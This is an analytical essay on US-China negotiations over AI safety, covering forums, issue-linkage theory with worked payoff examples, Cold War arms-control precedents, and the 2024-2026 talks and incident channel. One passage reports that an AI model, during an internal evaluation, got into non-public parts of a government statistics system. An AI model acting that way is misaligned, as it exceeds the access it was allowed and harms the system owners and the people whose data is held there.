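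American opposition is a bigger obstacle for now. Stan reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, Trump discussed AI with Xi. The present administration is evidently willing to accept some things in talks with China that it rejects in global ones, so people who want results before January 2029 have a good practical reason to prefer bilateral talks.

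China has created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi announced in Shanghai on 17 July, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). It will be based in Shanghai and is open to every country. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries build, use and govern AI and catch up with richer ones. In his speech that day, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi listed both the danger of thinking machines and the widening gap between countries as questions for the world, and WAICO mostly addresses the gap.

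It therefore competes less with the incident channel than with American efforts to sell AI abroad. Xiao writes that some people in Washington took it as a reply to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on the supply chains for chips and AI. They could also turn Cai's argument around and say that if China should not have to accept rules written in Washington, the United States should not be expected to accept rules from an organisation that China founded and hosts. Open membership answers part of this objection, but much would depend on who funds and runs the organisation.

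The other two forums leave China out. In 2024 the United States and nine other members launched a network of government AI safety institutes to compare methods of testing models. These friendly governments can share more with each other than Singer or Sheehan would want Americans to share with China, because they run less risk of helping a rival. They can also test any Chinese model whose weights are public. But they cannot ask its developer how it was trained, or examine a model before release, when withholding it would still help.

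A US-led coalition has more power, because its members could include the countries that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The research assistants at Fudan University point to the MATCH Act, a bill that would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. The bill had advanced in a House committee by May. Such a coalition suits McGuire's strategy well. The coalition could also agree on safety standards among a few governments and later invite China to join. Qing Yuan condemns such clubs for bypassing the UN and says they have damaged the trust needed for joint work on military AI and risk assessment.

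Miailhe suggests that the United States and China first agree on limits to prevent loss of control and malicious use, starting with how to detect and respond to incidents, and then bring in other countries. Sun has a similar plan for the nuclear statement. This sequence seems the most practical way to combine speed with legitimacy. But the other countries would join an agreement whose main terms two powers had already written, which is uncomfortably close to the closed club that Cai opposes.

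### How a larger forum would change the bargain

Moving the talks to a multilateral forum would probably make it harder to keep chips out of them. The Chinese records of the two autumn summits put AI safety and trade in separate passages, while the Shanghai chair's statement includes both in a single document. It calls for international crisis mechanisms and joint action against terrorists who use AI, as well as global rules on AI trade, fair competition between companies and stable supply chains. These are general principles, but a delegation that wanted to raise export controls could cite them.

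China would also have allies in a larger forum. The five countries in the Commerce Department's November rule have an interest in American licences but no seat in the US-China dialogue. They could join China in asking for looser controls, but they could also offer something the United States wants, such as checks on who is renting chips in their data centres. Washington would face more demands, but it would be talking to the governments best placed to stop chip diversion.

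Taiwan is harder to include because it is not a member of the UN, and China would almost certainly keep it out of WAICO. Yet the inspection scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten propose starts in the factories of Taiwan's TSMC. A US-led coalition could include Taiwan but not China, so any agreement on counting chips would need a side arrangement to bring in both.

Open models would be harder to bargain away in multilateral talks. In talks between two governments, China could in principle restrict them in return for chips, as Mallaby suggests. But Xinhua says that users have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, and the Shanghai statement calls open source an important way to spread the benefits of AI. Developing countries that rely on these models would want something in return for losing them, perhaps computing power, training or cheap access to closed models. The Nuclear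 Non-Proliferation Treaty rested on a similar exchange. China would also have to explain to those countries why it had encouraged them to build on open models and then agreed with Washington to stop releasing the best ones.

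## When linking issues helps a negotiation and when it harms it

Linking a second issue to a negotiation can make an agreement possible, as it would if China restricted its open models in return for chips. It can also wreck something both sides may have wanted, as it would if China walked out of the AI dialogue over Taiwan. Between 1979 and 1983, political scientists and economists worked out much of what distinguishes the two kinds of linkage, soon after a decade in which American presidents had tried to tie arms control to Soviet behaviour elsewhere.

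### Why governments tie issues together

In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) describes several kinds of linkage. Sometimes a state links issues because the other side has coerced or threatened it. Linkage can also be mutual, when two governments acting independently would get a result they both like less than an available alternative.

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) thought that most of the well-known linkage proposals of the time came from countries that were strong on one issue and wanted to use that strength on others. They added a friendlier reason for linking issues, taken from the economics of trade. Two people exchange goods when each wants what the other has more than what they give up, and governments can do the same with issues. A country that cares a lot about shipping lanes and little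 about fishing rights can give way on fishing in return for concessions on shipping.

Negotiators can therefore choose the agenda. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, meaning a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy an existing zone, in which case negotiators do better to remove the issue. He found that adding and removing parties has similar effects. He also warned that bigger packages need more information and can interact in unforeseen ways. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that early work on linkage stressed these added difficulties.

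In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) focused more on whether the issues belong together. Tactical linkage joins unrelated subjects to gain leverage. Substantive linkage rests on a shared understanding of how the subjects affect each other, which can change as knowledge does. Unlike soybean purchases, chips are connected to AI safety, because developers need them to train the models that cause the worry. But Washington and Beijing do not share an understanding of that connection. McGuire thinks fewer chips would make China less dangerous, while Chinese officials say chip controls damage the trust that cooperation needs. The two governments could still trade concessions on chips for concessions on safety, but they would have different reasons for doing so.

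Haas thought that negotiators could also package issues too early. His example was the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, where weaker states had insisted on packaging subjects he considered "united only by the fact that they are situated on or under the water". The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this and calls it "really wrong". The outcome partly supports both views. In 1982 the conference adopted a single convention on navigation, fishing and much else, which most countries eventually joined, but the United States stayed out, mainly because it objected to the part on seabed mining.

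### Chips for testing, in numbers

Suppose China could require its developers to test open-weight models before release, and the United States could loosen its chip licences. The table gives each government's gain or loss from each step. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| China tests its open-weight models | +4 | −1 |
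| The US loosens chip licences | −2 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

China would refuse a deal on the testing alone because it would lose 1, and the United States would refuse a deal that only loosened the licences because it would lose 2. If the two governments agree to both, each gains 2. Mallaby's bargain has roughly this form.

The result depends on the probability *p* that China keeps its word. If the United States delivers the chips either way and gains nothing from tests that never take place, its expected gain is 4*p* − 2, which is positive only if *p* is greater than one half. An American official who remembers how briefly the 2015 agreement on cyber theft lasted might well estimate *p* to be lower than that.

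China has a similar problem, since a later president could cancel the licences. If China tests its models and gets the chips with probability *r*, its expected gain is 3*r* − 1, so testing is worthwhile only if *r* is greater than one third. China can accept more doubt than the United States in this example because it loses less by testing than Washington loses by licensing the chips.

The deal's value to the United States also depends heavily on how much Washington fears Chinese progress. If loosening the licences harms the United States by 6 units instead of 2, the package leaves it 2 worse off even when China complies perfectly. Compensation would not help either, because China would gain only 2. If the units were money, China would have to hand over its whole gain just to bring the United States back to zero.

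Much of the disagreement between Mallaby and McGuire over the value of the controls is about this number, so they could disagree about the deal even if they fully agreed on the theory of linkage.

Selling the chips in instalments can reduce both China's incentive to cheat and the American loss if it does, provided cheating is caught quickly. Suppose there are four quarterly batches, each a loss of 0.5 to the United States and a gain of 0.75 to China, and in return China accepts a quarter's testing, which it counts as a loss of 0.25. If China takes the first batch, skips the tests and is caught at once, the United States loses 0.5 instead of 2. China gains 0.75, compared with 2 if it had complied for all four quarters. But if American officials took three quarters to notice, China would gain 2.25 and do better by cheating. China would also be tempted to cheat in the last quarter, when it had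 no further batches to lose, so a fixed end date would be a mistake. These figures leave out the chance that a single untested model does far more damage than the table assumes.

### Evidence that packages work

The best evidence on whether linkage produces agreements comes from a field far from AI. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Because historians tend to remember signed treaties, he also collected data on talks that failed. He then compared otherwise similar negotiations with and without an offer to link the alliance to trade, and found that such offers substantially raised the chance of agreement.

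This is encouraging for advocates of a package deal, but those governments were looking for allies. The United States and China are trying to limit the harm they do each other, and the chips one would sell could help the buyer compete with the seller. A trade concession to a future ally doesn't usually have that drawback.

McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, studied how governments bargain when issues are linked. Negotiators usually have a reason to exaggerate their losses. If China's real loss from testing is 1, its diplomats may claim that it is 3 to get more chips. McKibben argued that this temptation weakens when the two sides care most about different issues, because each then benefits from making clear which issue it would give up. She interviewed European Union officials and found that governments offered concessions more willingly when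 their priorities differed. But EU governments know each other well and negotiate constantly. A Chinese delegation that revealed how much it needed American chips might reasonably fear that Washington would use the information to tighten the controls.

McKibben also describes work by the political scientist T. Clifton Morgan on why linkage often fails. In his account, the benefits of adding an issue sometimes don't outweigh the drawbacks. And when both sides care most about the same issue, adding another can prevent an agreement that was possible before.

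Another weakness of the table above is that it treats each government as having a single set of preferences. In Washington, Nvidia would gain from looser licences, while many members of Congress would count them as a heavy loss. Linking issues can also help with such domestic divisions. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American farm trade negotiations with Japan and Europe from 1970 to 1999. Japanese and European farmers resisted opening their markets, but linking agriculture to industrial trade gave everyone else more to gain or lose. She found that such linkage encouraged liberalisation when a formal institution tied the two subjects together, because this made the link more credible. The US-China dialogue has no comparable rules to hold a package together.

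A president can also use linkage to get more of what he wants. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) models a president negotiating with a foreign government while Congress holds a veto. Congress blocks any change on one issue, and the foreign government blocks any change on another. By linking the two issues, the president can offer each side a gain that makes up for its loss, and can choose a combination close to what he already wanted.

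Between 1969 and 1972, Richard Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since World War II. Taiwan's textile makers posed a similar threat to American producers, and Nixon had similar leverage over Taiwan, but he refused to link textiles to other issues there. Musgrave concludes that a president's ability to keep issues separate may matter more than the ability to link them.

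The White House decides what the US negotiates over, including AI. An administration that wanted a trade deal before an election might judge a chip concession to be much less harmful than its own security officials would. A package of linked issues can therefore benefit both negotiators and still be a bad deal for one of the countries.

### An incident channel, which both sides want

Now suppose the governments can also open the incident channel, which is worth 1 to each of them. Both would agree to it without a concession on another issue. If they agree to open it only after they settle a separate dispute, and those talks collapse with probability *q*, the channel's expected value to each side falls to 1 − *q*. With a 40 percent chance of collapse, linking the two issues reduces each side's expected value by 0.4 and brings no gain in return.

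The one good argument for still tying the channel to the dispute is that the channel might help settle it. Suppose the channel is worth 1 to each side, and a chips-for-testing deal is worth 2 but has an even chance of failing. Kept separate, the two agreements have an expected value of 1 + (½ × 2), or 2. Tied together, they are worth 3 if the talks succeed and nothing if they fail. Linking them is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of failure from one half to less than one third, which is a lot to expect from a telephone line.

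Linking the issues also relies on a threat that may not be believable. If Washington says it will not open the channel without a chip deal, it is threatening to give up something it wants. Such a threat works better for whichever side cares less about the channel. If the channel were worth 3 to the United States and 0.5 to China, Beijing would lose little by refusing it and could ask for something in return for agreeing. A government that seems too eager for a safety agreement can therefore give the other side leverage, even when both would benefit from the agreement.

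The examples suggest that governments should link issues that would each leave one side worse off, as long as the gains cover the losses, and should separate issues from which both sides gain. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) likewise finds conditions in which governments do better by delinking domestic and international issues.

Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, give a reason to qualify the rule. They argue that governments can keep international agreements on different subjects separate when progress on one helps the other, since they benefit anyway, but combine them when progress on one harms the other. They tested this argument on environmental agreements. The later history of the ozone treaty gives an example of such harm. Companies replaced the chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer with others that warmed the climate, and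 in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cover the replacements too.

Looser chip licences could help Chinese companies train more capable models, which would raise the danger from any they released without testing. This is a reason to link licences to testing even if China would have agreed to test without getting anything in return. An incident channel does not harm trade or chip policy in this way, so there is still a case for keeping it separate from them.

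### Arms control with the Soviet Union

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, made linkage a general policy. Soon after taking office in 1969, Nixon wrote to his defense secretary that the great issues were "fundamentally interrelated" and that the Soviets should learn they could not enjoy cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I*, which prints the letter, describes how he and Kissinger tied progress on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. That October, they told the Soviet ambassador that if Moscow did "something in Vietnam", the United States might do something dramatic to improve relations.

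The policy's main test came in 1972. In March, less than two months before a planned summit in Moscow, North Vietnam launched an offensive with largely Soviet supplies. According to the Nixon Foundation, Nixon wrote that he would cancel the summit unless the situation improved substantially by 15 May or the Soviets agreed to work with him to end the war. In early May he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which gave Moscow a good reason to cancel too. Neither side cancelled, and later that month Nixon went to Moscow and signed the first SALT agreement and a treaty limiting missile defences. The war went on, and the Paris peace agreement was not signed until January 1973.

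The State Department history credits linkage with helping to produce détente and SALT. Linkage probably did give the Soviets a reason to take the wider relationship seriously, but the evidence that it got Nixon what he had asked for on Vietnam is weak. Soviet leaders seem to have wanted the summit largely because Nixon had just been to China. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, told Kissinger that cancelling it would be "quite a big gift to the Chinese". Nixon also wanted the arms agreement himself when the time came to carry out the threat. Both governments saw limits on missiles as a gain, so neither was willing to lose them over a third country.

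In December 1978 the Americans thought they were close to finishing SALT II, and the White House alerted television networks to a possible announcement of a summit in mid-January. Jimmy Carter had just decided to open full diplomatic relations with China, and he assured the public that this would have no effect on SALT. Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected* called that "wishful thinking", because the announcement never came. Carter's assurance could not keep the two issues separate, though China may not have been the whole reason the announcement never came, since technical disagreements over the treaty also remained.

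Carter and Brezhnev finally signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The outline they had inherited set an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers on each side, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty* (1979). The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. The White House (1980) said he still believed that ratifying the treaty was in the interest of American security, but that the invasion had made it inappropriate to consider it then.

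By Carter's own account, the United States put aside a treaty that was good for it because of Soviet conduct on another subject. The invasion of Afghanistan made a vote for any agreement with Moscow hard to defend in Washington, but it did not make the limits on missiles less useful. Critics were already calling the treaty a sellout, and senators disagreed at the time about whether it was already failing before the invasion, so Afghanistan may only have hastened its end.

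The SALT II limits outlasted the treaty's prospects of ratification. *Carter and Brezhnev sign the SALT II treaty* notes that both countries agreed to respect them during the 1980s. Each could watch the other's missiles by satellite and keep complying as long as the other did, without a vote or a meeting. That fits Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel quite well, although AI developers' precautions are much harder to observe than missiles.

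The INF Treaty is the clearest case for taking an issue out of a package. At Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev tied every nuclear cut to limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. In February 1987 he separated medium-range missiles from the rest of the package, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December.

Not everyone thought this was wise, because Soviet and allied forces greatly outnumbered NATO's in tanks and troops, and NATO relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. Removing the missiles could therefore make the imbalance in conventional forces more dangerous. When Western governments raised this in 1987, Gorbachev complained of "an endless chain of more and more linkages". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Linkages of Strategy* answered that the linkages already existed and that the only question was whether negotiators should recognise them. Johnson and Urpelainen would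 expect governments to combine the subjects in this situation. Instead, governments signed the missile treaty first and a separate treaty on conventional forces in 1990. Negotiators can also deal with connected issues in turn, if they expect the talks to continue.

### Incidents at sea

During the same Moscow summit, on 25 May 1972, representatives of the two navies signed a much smaller agreement. American and Soviet warships had spent years shadowing one another, and some had collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, banned simulated attacks on its ships, and set out signals for announcing dangerous manoeuvres. It did not limit how many ships either navy could have or where they could sail. The navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

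The agreement outlasted the invasion of Afghanistan, the boycott of the Moscow Olympics, and the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner in 1983, which killed 269 people. Political disputes sometimes affected it. After a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany in 1985, a quarrel over how to receive the visiting delegation disrupted that year's meeting, but captains kept using the rules.

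It is probably the best precedent for an incident channel. Both navies stood to lose ships and sailors, and a commander who followed the rules protected his own crew first. Naval officers ran the meetings, with little publicity, so politicians gained less by cancelling them. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a 2026 student essay from China Focus, makes a similar case for AI, arguing that "mutual vulnerability makes a notification channel self-enforcing".

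That goes a little too far. Both sides benefit from having a channel, but a government whose own system has failed may prefer to say nothing. A laboratory can also hide a great deal, whereas an American warship that nearly hit a Soviet one couldn't hide it from the other captain. The naval agreement also came out of the linked summit that Nixon had threatened to cancel, so a separate track may need good relations to get started, even if it can survive without them afterwards.

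### The oasis and the desert

Washington and Beijing also have a naval safety agreement, signed in 1998, but it lacked the same protection. In August 2022, China cancelled the meetings under that agreement, along with two other sets of military talks, in retaliation for Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The talks were meant to help avoid accidents, and they were most needed then, while Chinese forces were firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan.

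One explanation is that China did not regard them as a shared gain. Chinese officers have long suspected that safety rules make it more comfortable for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast, and Beijing would rather they left. In the example's terms, an American official might have written +1 for each side, but a Chinese officer would have written something near zero. The rule for separating issues works only as well as negotiators can guess what the other side wants.

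Climate change is a harder case, because China did say it wanted cooperation. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, called it a "standalone issue" in January 2021 and promised not to trade other American interests for progress on it. In September, when Kerry was visiting Tianjin, Wang Yi rejected the idea. He said the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too.

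For a while he seemed to be bluffing. Two months later the countries issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow, although relations had hardly improved. But after Pelosi's visit, China suspended the climate talks as well. They resumed about three months later, after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. The military talks took more than a year to restart, following the Woodside summit in November 2023.

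China did this again in 2024. On 17 July its foreign ministry said that it had suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. The two governments had held the first round only the previous November.

China appears to have gained little. The United States went on selling arms to Taiwan after both suspensions. The next Speaker of the House, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in 2023 instead of going to Taipei, but probably more out of fear of further military exercises than because of the suspended climate talks. The China Focus essay draws on William Norris, a scholar of economic pressure, who argues that such pressure works only when the demand is small enough for the target to accept. A change in Taiwan policy is too large a demand, and neither Washington nor Beijing will make one to save a working group.

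Beijing may not have expected a concession. Suspending talks shows anger, does a government little harm, and is easy to undo. Stein points out that whether a side can reverse a threatened action affects how believable the threat is. Because a government can restart a dialogue with one announcement, it is tempted to suspend talks in every crisis, even if it would like them to continue. The United States has done this too. In February 2023, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing over a Chinese spy balloon.

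### If one side refuses to keep issues apart

Keeping issues strictly separate requires both governments to cooperate, since neither can make the other attend. Kerry kept his side of the arrangement, and the talks still stopped for three months. No clause in the terms of reference will prevent Beijing from closing the AI dialogue over an arms sale.

Washington can still limit its losses by refusing to add links of its own. If China suspended the incident channel over Taiwan and the United States responded by cancelling an exchange on test methods, it would add a second loss to the first. Nixon's refusal to link textiles and security in Taiwan shows that leaders sometimes choose not to use the leverage they have. That restraint is harder to sustain against a rival because critics at home will call it weakness, as Carter found.

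The form of an agreement also affects how easily one side can use it as leverage in another dispute. Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons only four months after China suspended the arms control talks, where officials might have discussed nuclear risks in detail. The one-sentence statement requires no further meetings that either side could suspend, but it also does less than a working forum could. The most durable arrangements seem to be ones that each side can keep following on its own, such as the SALT II limits, or that people use for their own protection, such as the naval rules.

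An incident channel falls in between. Each government can staff its own end without the other's permission, but the channel works only if the other side answers. After the US shot down the Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. A line that technical staff use every month for minor problems would be harder to ignore than one reserved for ministers in a catastrophe. Joint testing of models is more exposed than either, because it stops being useful as soon as one side stays away.

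## What the official AI talks have produced, and whether pressure stopped them

The United States and China have confirmed only two official sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The other results came from presidential summits, where AI was one of many subjects.

| Meeting | Who led | Format | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; China's foreign ministry | Separate AI talks | Exchange of views, no joint statement |
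| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Summit | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Summit | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He | Round of trade talks | First session of the new dialogue; US proposal for incident alerts |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | State visit | A named dialogue and an incident channel |
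| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Meeting during a regional summit | "Minimum guardrails", undefined; by the US account, human involvement in military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology and Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at Biden's National Security Council, led the American delegation in Geneva. Chhabra later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Four other bodies attended in support, including the industry ministry and the internet regulator, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

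The US and Chinese delegations in Geneva probably differed less than in the usual American account of technical experts facing Chinese diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in July 2026, describes the Geneva channel as the work of generalist diplomats and White House staff, and finds that the meeting sorely lacked technical expertise. Some of the Chinese agencies that attended also regulate AI at home.

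The Chinese foreign ministry department that manages the whole relationship with the United States led the Chinese side in Geneva, rather than the ministry's arms control department. Geopolitechs thinks China treated the talks as a way to steady that relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. If so, the complaints about chip controls have a simpler explanation than McGuire's view that China comes to safety talks to get technology. Diplomats responsible for the whole relationship tend to raise its biggest grievance, whatever the meeting is about.

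The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. Their public summary gave no details, but they probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The two sides disagreed about whether the UN should have the central role in setting global rules for AI.

Afterwards the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both wanted to continue and later agreed to a second round, but it never took place. Asia Society blames the staffing, because no agency with real expertise in frontier models, or authority over them, had ever been responsible for the talks, so the channel disappeared along with the State Department post when Trump replaced Biden.

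This explains why nothing survived the change of president, but not why the two governments didn't meet again in the eight months before it. The American election may have been one reason, since Chinese officials could not know who would carry out any agreement. For more than a year after Trump took office, his officials were lukewarm about safety talks and concentrated on chips.

The only concrete result of the period was the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which came from the presidents themselves. In July 2026 Asia Society still considered it the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. It is hard to tell whether the Geneva talks contributed. Six months of contact may have made the statement easier to write, but each government already thought the policy was sensible, so the leaders might have agreed anyway.

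### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Only China formally announced the agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Two months later, Washington had still not issued its own statement. Trump told Fox News that he had discussed guardrails with Xi, but that they were a little hard to put in place while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the governments would set up a "protocol" on best practices.

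Officials took four months to convene the first session. On 20 September, He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Besides AI, the agenda covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and extending an earlier trade arrangement. None of the three is an AI specialist, and the article names no technical official among those present.

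*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced the incident notification channel.

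Roytburg writes that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. China agreed to the incident channel even though neither government announced any loosening. This is the best evidence so far that the two countries can agree on a safety measure without a deal on chips. But China got other things it wanted from the visit, including the tariff cuts and a longer trade truce, so the channel may have been part of an informal package.

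China's summary of the visit has eight outcomes. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue alongside Iran, drug trafficking and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. Separately from the eight outcomes, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

In public, Trump still opposed new rules. In his post about leaving AI as it was, written before the White House meeting, he added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. He could accept an incident channel and still reject regulation, because a channel places no limits on what American companies may build. He would find it harder to accept an agreement that required tests before release.

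### What the incident channel still lacks

By 17 November the two governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, how serious an incident had to be, or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

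An incident from June 2026 illustrates the difficulty. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service covering Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Suppose the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead. OpenAI would have to notice the intrusion and report it to the US government, though it isn't clear which agency would handle the report. That agency would have to decide whether an intrusion into health statistics was serious enough to warn China about. The warning would then have to reach a Chinese office that could quickly find the right ministry, and officials there would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. If Chinese technicians had already found the intrusion, a late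 warning might look like an excuse.

Some American officials might also object that a warning would tell Beijing that an American model could break into that particular system, and perhaps how. Beijing would face the same problem if a Chinese model broke into an American system. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on the minimum a first warning must contain, such as the time, the network and a statement that nobody ordered the intrusion, and leaving other details for investigators to argue about later.

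The companies may be willing to help. On 23 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Amodei told the same meeting that governments should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, which require the least from them. That is reasonable, but a government can announce an alert system without settling any of the harder questions in Amodei's first two steps.

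### Shenzhen and the missing session

Bessent expected the exchange planned for November to cover methods of testing models, the incident channel, and ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list these subjects.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In that time they also had to discuss trade, Iran's nuclear programme, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and Taiwan.

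Trump then told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. He added, "we didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. After the Beijing summit he had said, "we want to have some guardrails", so the idea had not become much more precise after six months of diplomacy.

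Bessent's claim about military AI is more specific, but he described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. First he told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, AsiaOne reports. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person might react too slowly. If AI controlled such a gun, the first version would require a person to take part in every decision to fire, while the second would probably allow the gun to fire by itself.

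Neither version appears in any written statement the governments released after the talks. In Xinhua's account, Xi called for human control of AI without referring to military decisions. He may have agreed to something in conversation that his officials did not want to write down, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as an agreement. In Lima, Xi agreed to a written sentence on nuclear weapons, so the absence of one here is a reason to doubt that he made this agreement.

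Bessent has no authority over the armed forces, which would have to carry out whatever the presidents agreed. The two militaries could record the understanding in the memorandum on crisis communication, which they had already agreed to sign. If defence officials leave AI out of that text, Bessent's account will be harder to believe.

It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date for it two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate session. China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. The ministry had also announced the AI session in September, so it might have been expected to announce a second one.

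This is weak evidence that the session did not happen, because officials could have discussed AI privately in Shenzhen. Bessent had also said that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, so both governments may count that meeting as the exchange they promised. If so, the second session was part of a one-hour meeting between the presidents. Neither side has described any comparison of testing methods, the most practical item on Bessent's list.

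### What each format gained and lost

Geneva was a separate track with its own delegations, while the 2026 dialogue began inside the trade consultation channel, which brought in much more senior people. A White House director and a State Department envoy led the US side in Geneva. The New York meeting was between Bessent, a cabinet secretary, and He, a vice premier. They could take a proposal to their presidents within days, and the incident channel went from an American suggestion to a joint announcement in less than a week. Officials at the Geneva level would probably have taken much longer to get approval.

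The trade talks also give the two governments regular reasons to meet. The New York talks were the eighth round, and Trump and Xi expect to have met four times in a year by the end of December. The Geneva talks had no such schedule. After the first meeting, neither government had an urgent reason to arrange a second, and nothing else on their agenda required one.

But negotiators now have to divide their attention between AI and trade. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy. Starting with farm trade makes sense for a trade negotiator who wants to build trust, but it could leave AI at the bottom of the agenda for as long as the farm talks continue.

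A trade dispute could do more damage to the AI dialogue. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and China's commerce ministry has said follow-up to the September talks will take place under the trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reports. If the truce lapses and the consultations stop, the dialogue may lose its meetings even if neither government has a complaint about AI.

The Chinese delegation raised chip controls in Geneva too, so those talks were not well protected from the dispute over them. The trade format may make it easier to leave export controls to the economic channels, as Kimmel wants. He Lifeng, for example, complained about American trade restrictions in a video call with Bessent in July. It is hard to know whether this separation worked in New York, since neither government has published an account of what the two sides said about AI.

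The trade format looks weakest on expertise. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate the many agencies that want a part in the talks. Asia Society also thinks that, in both countries, the people who know how to test models are usually not the people with the authority to make decisions about them.

On the American side, most of the testing expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, but participation is voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing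 its evaluations. If CAISI cannot share its results with the American public, it would need very clear permission to discuss its methods with China.

Another group of experts, at the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. These experts would be useful in talks about weapons of mass destruction, but much of what they know is classified.

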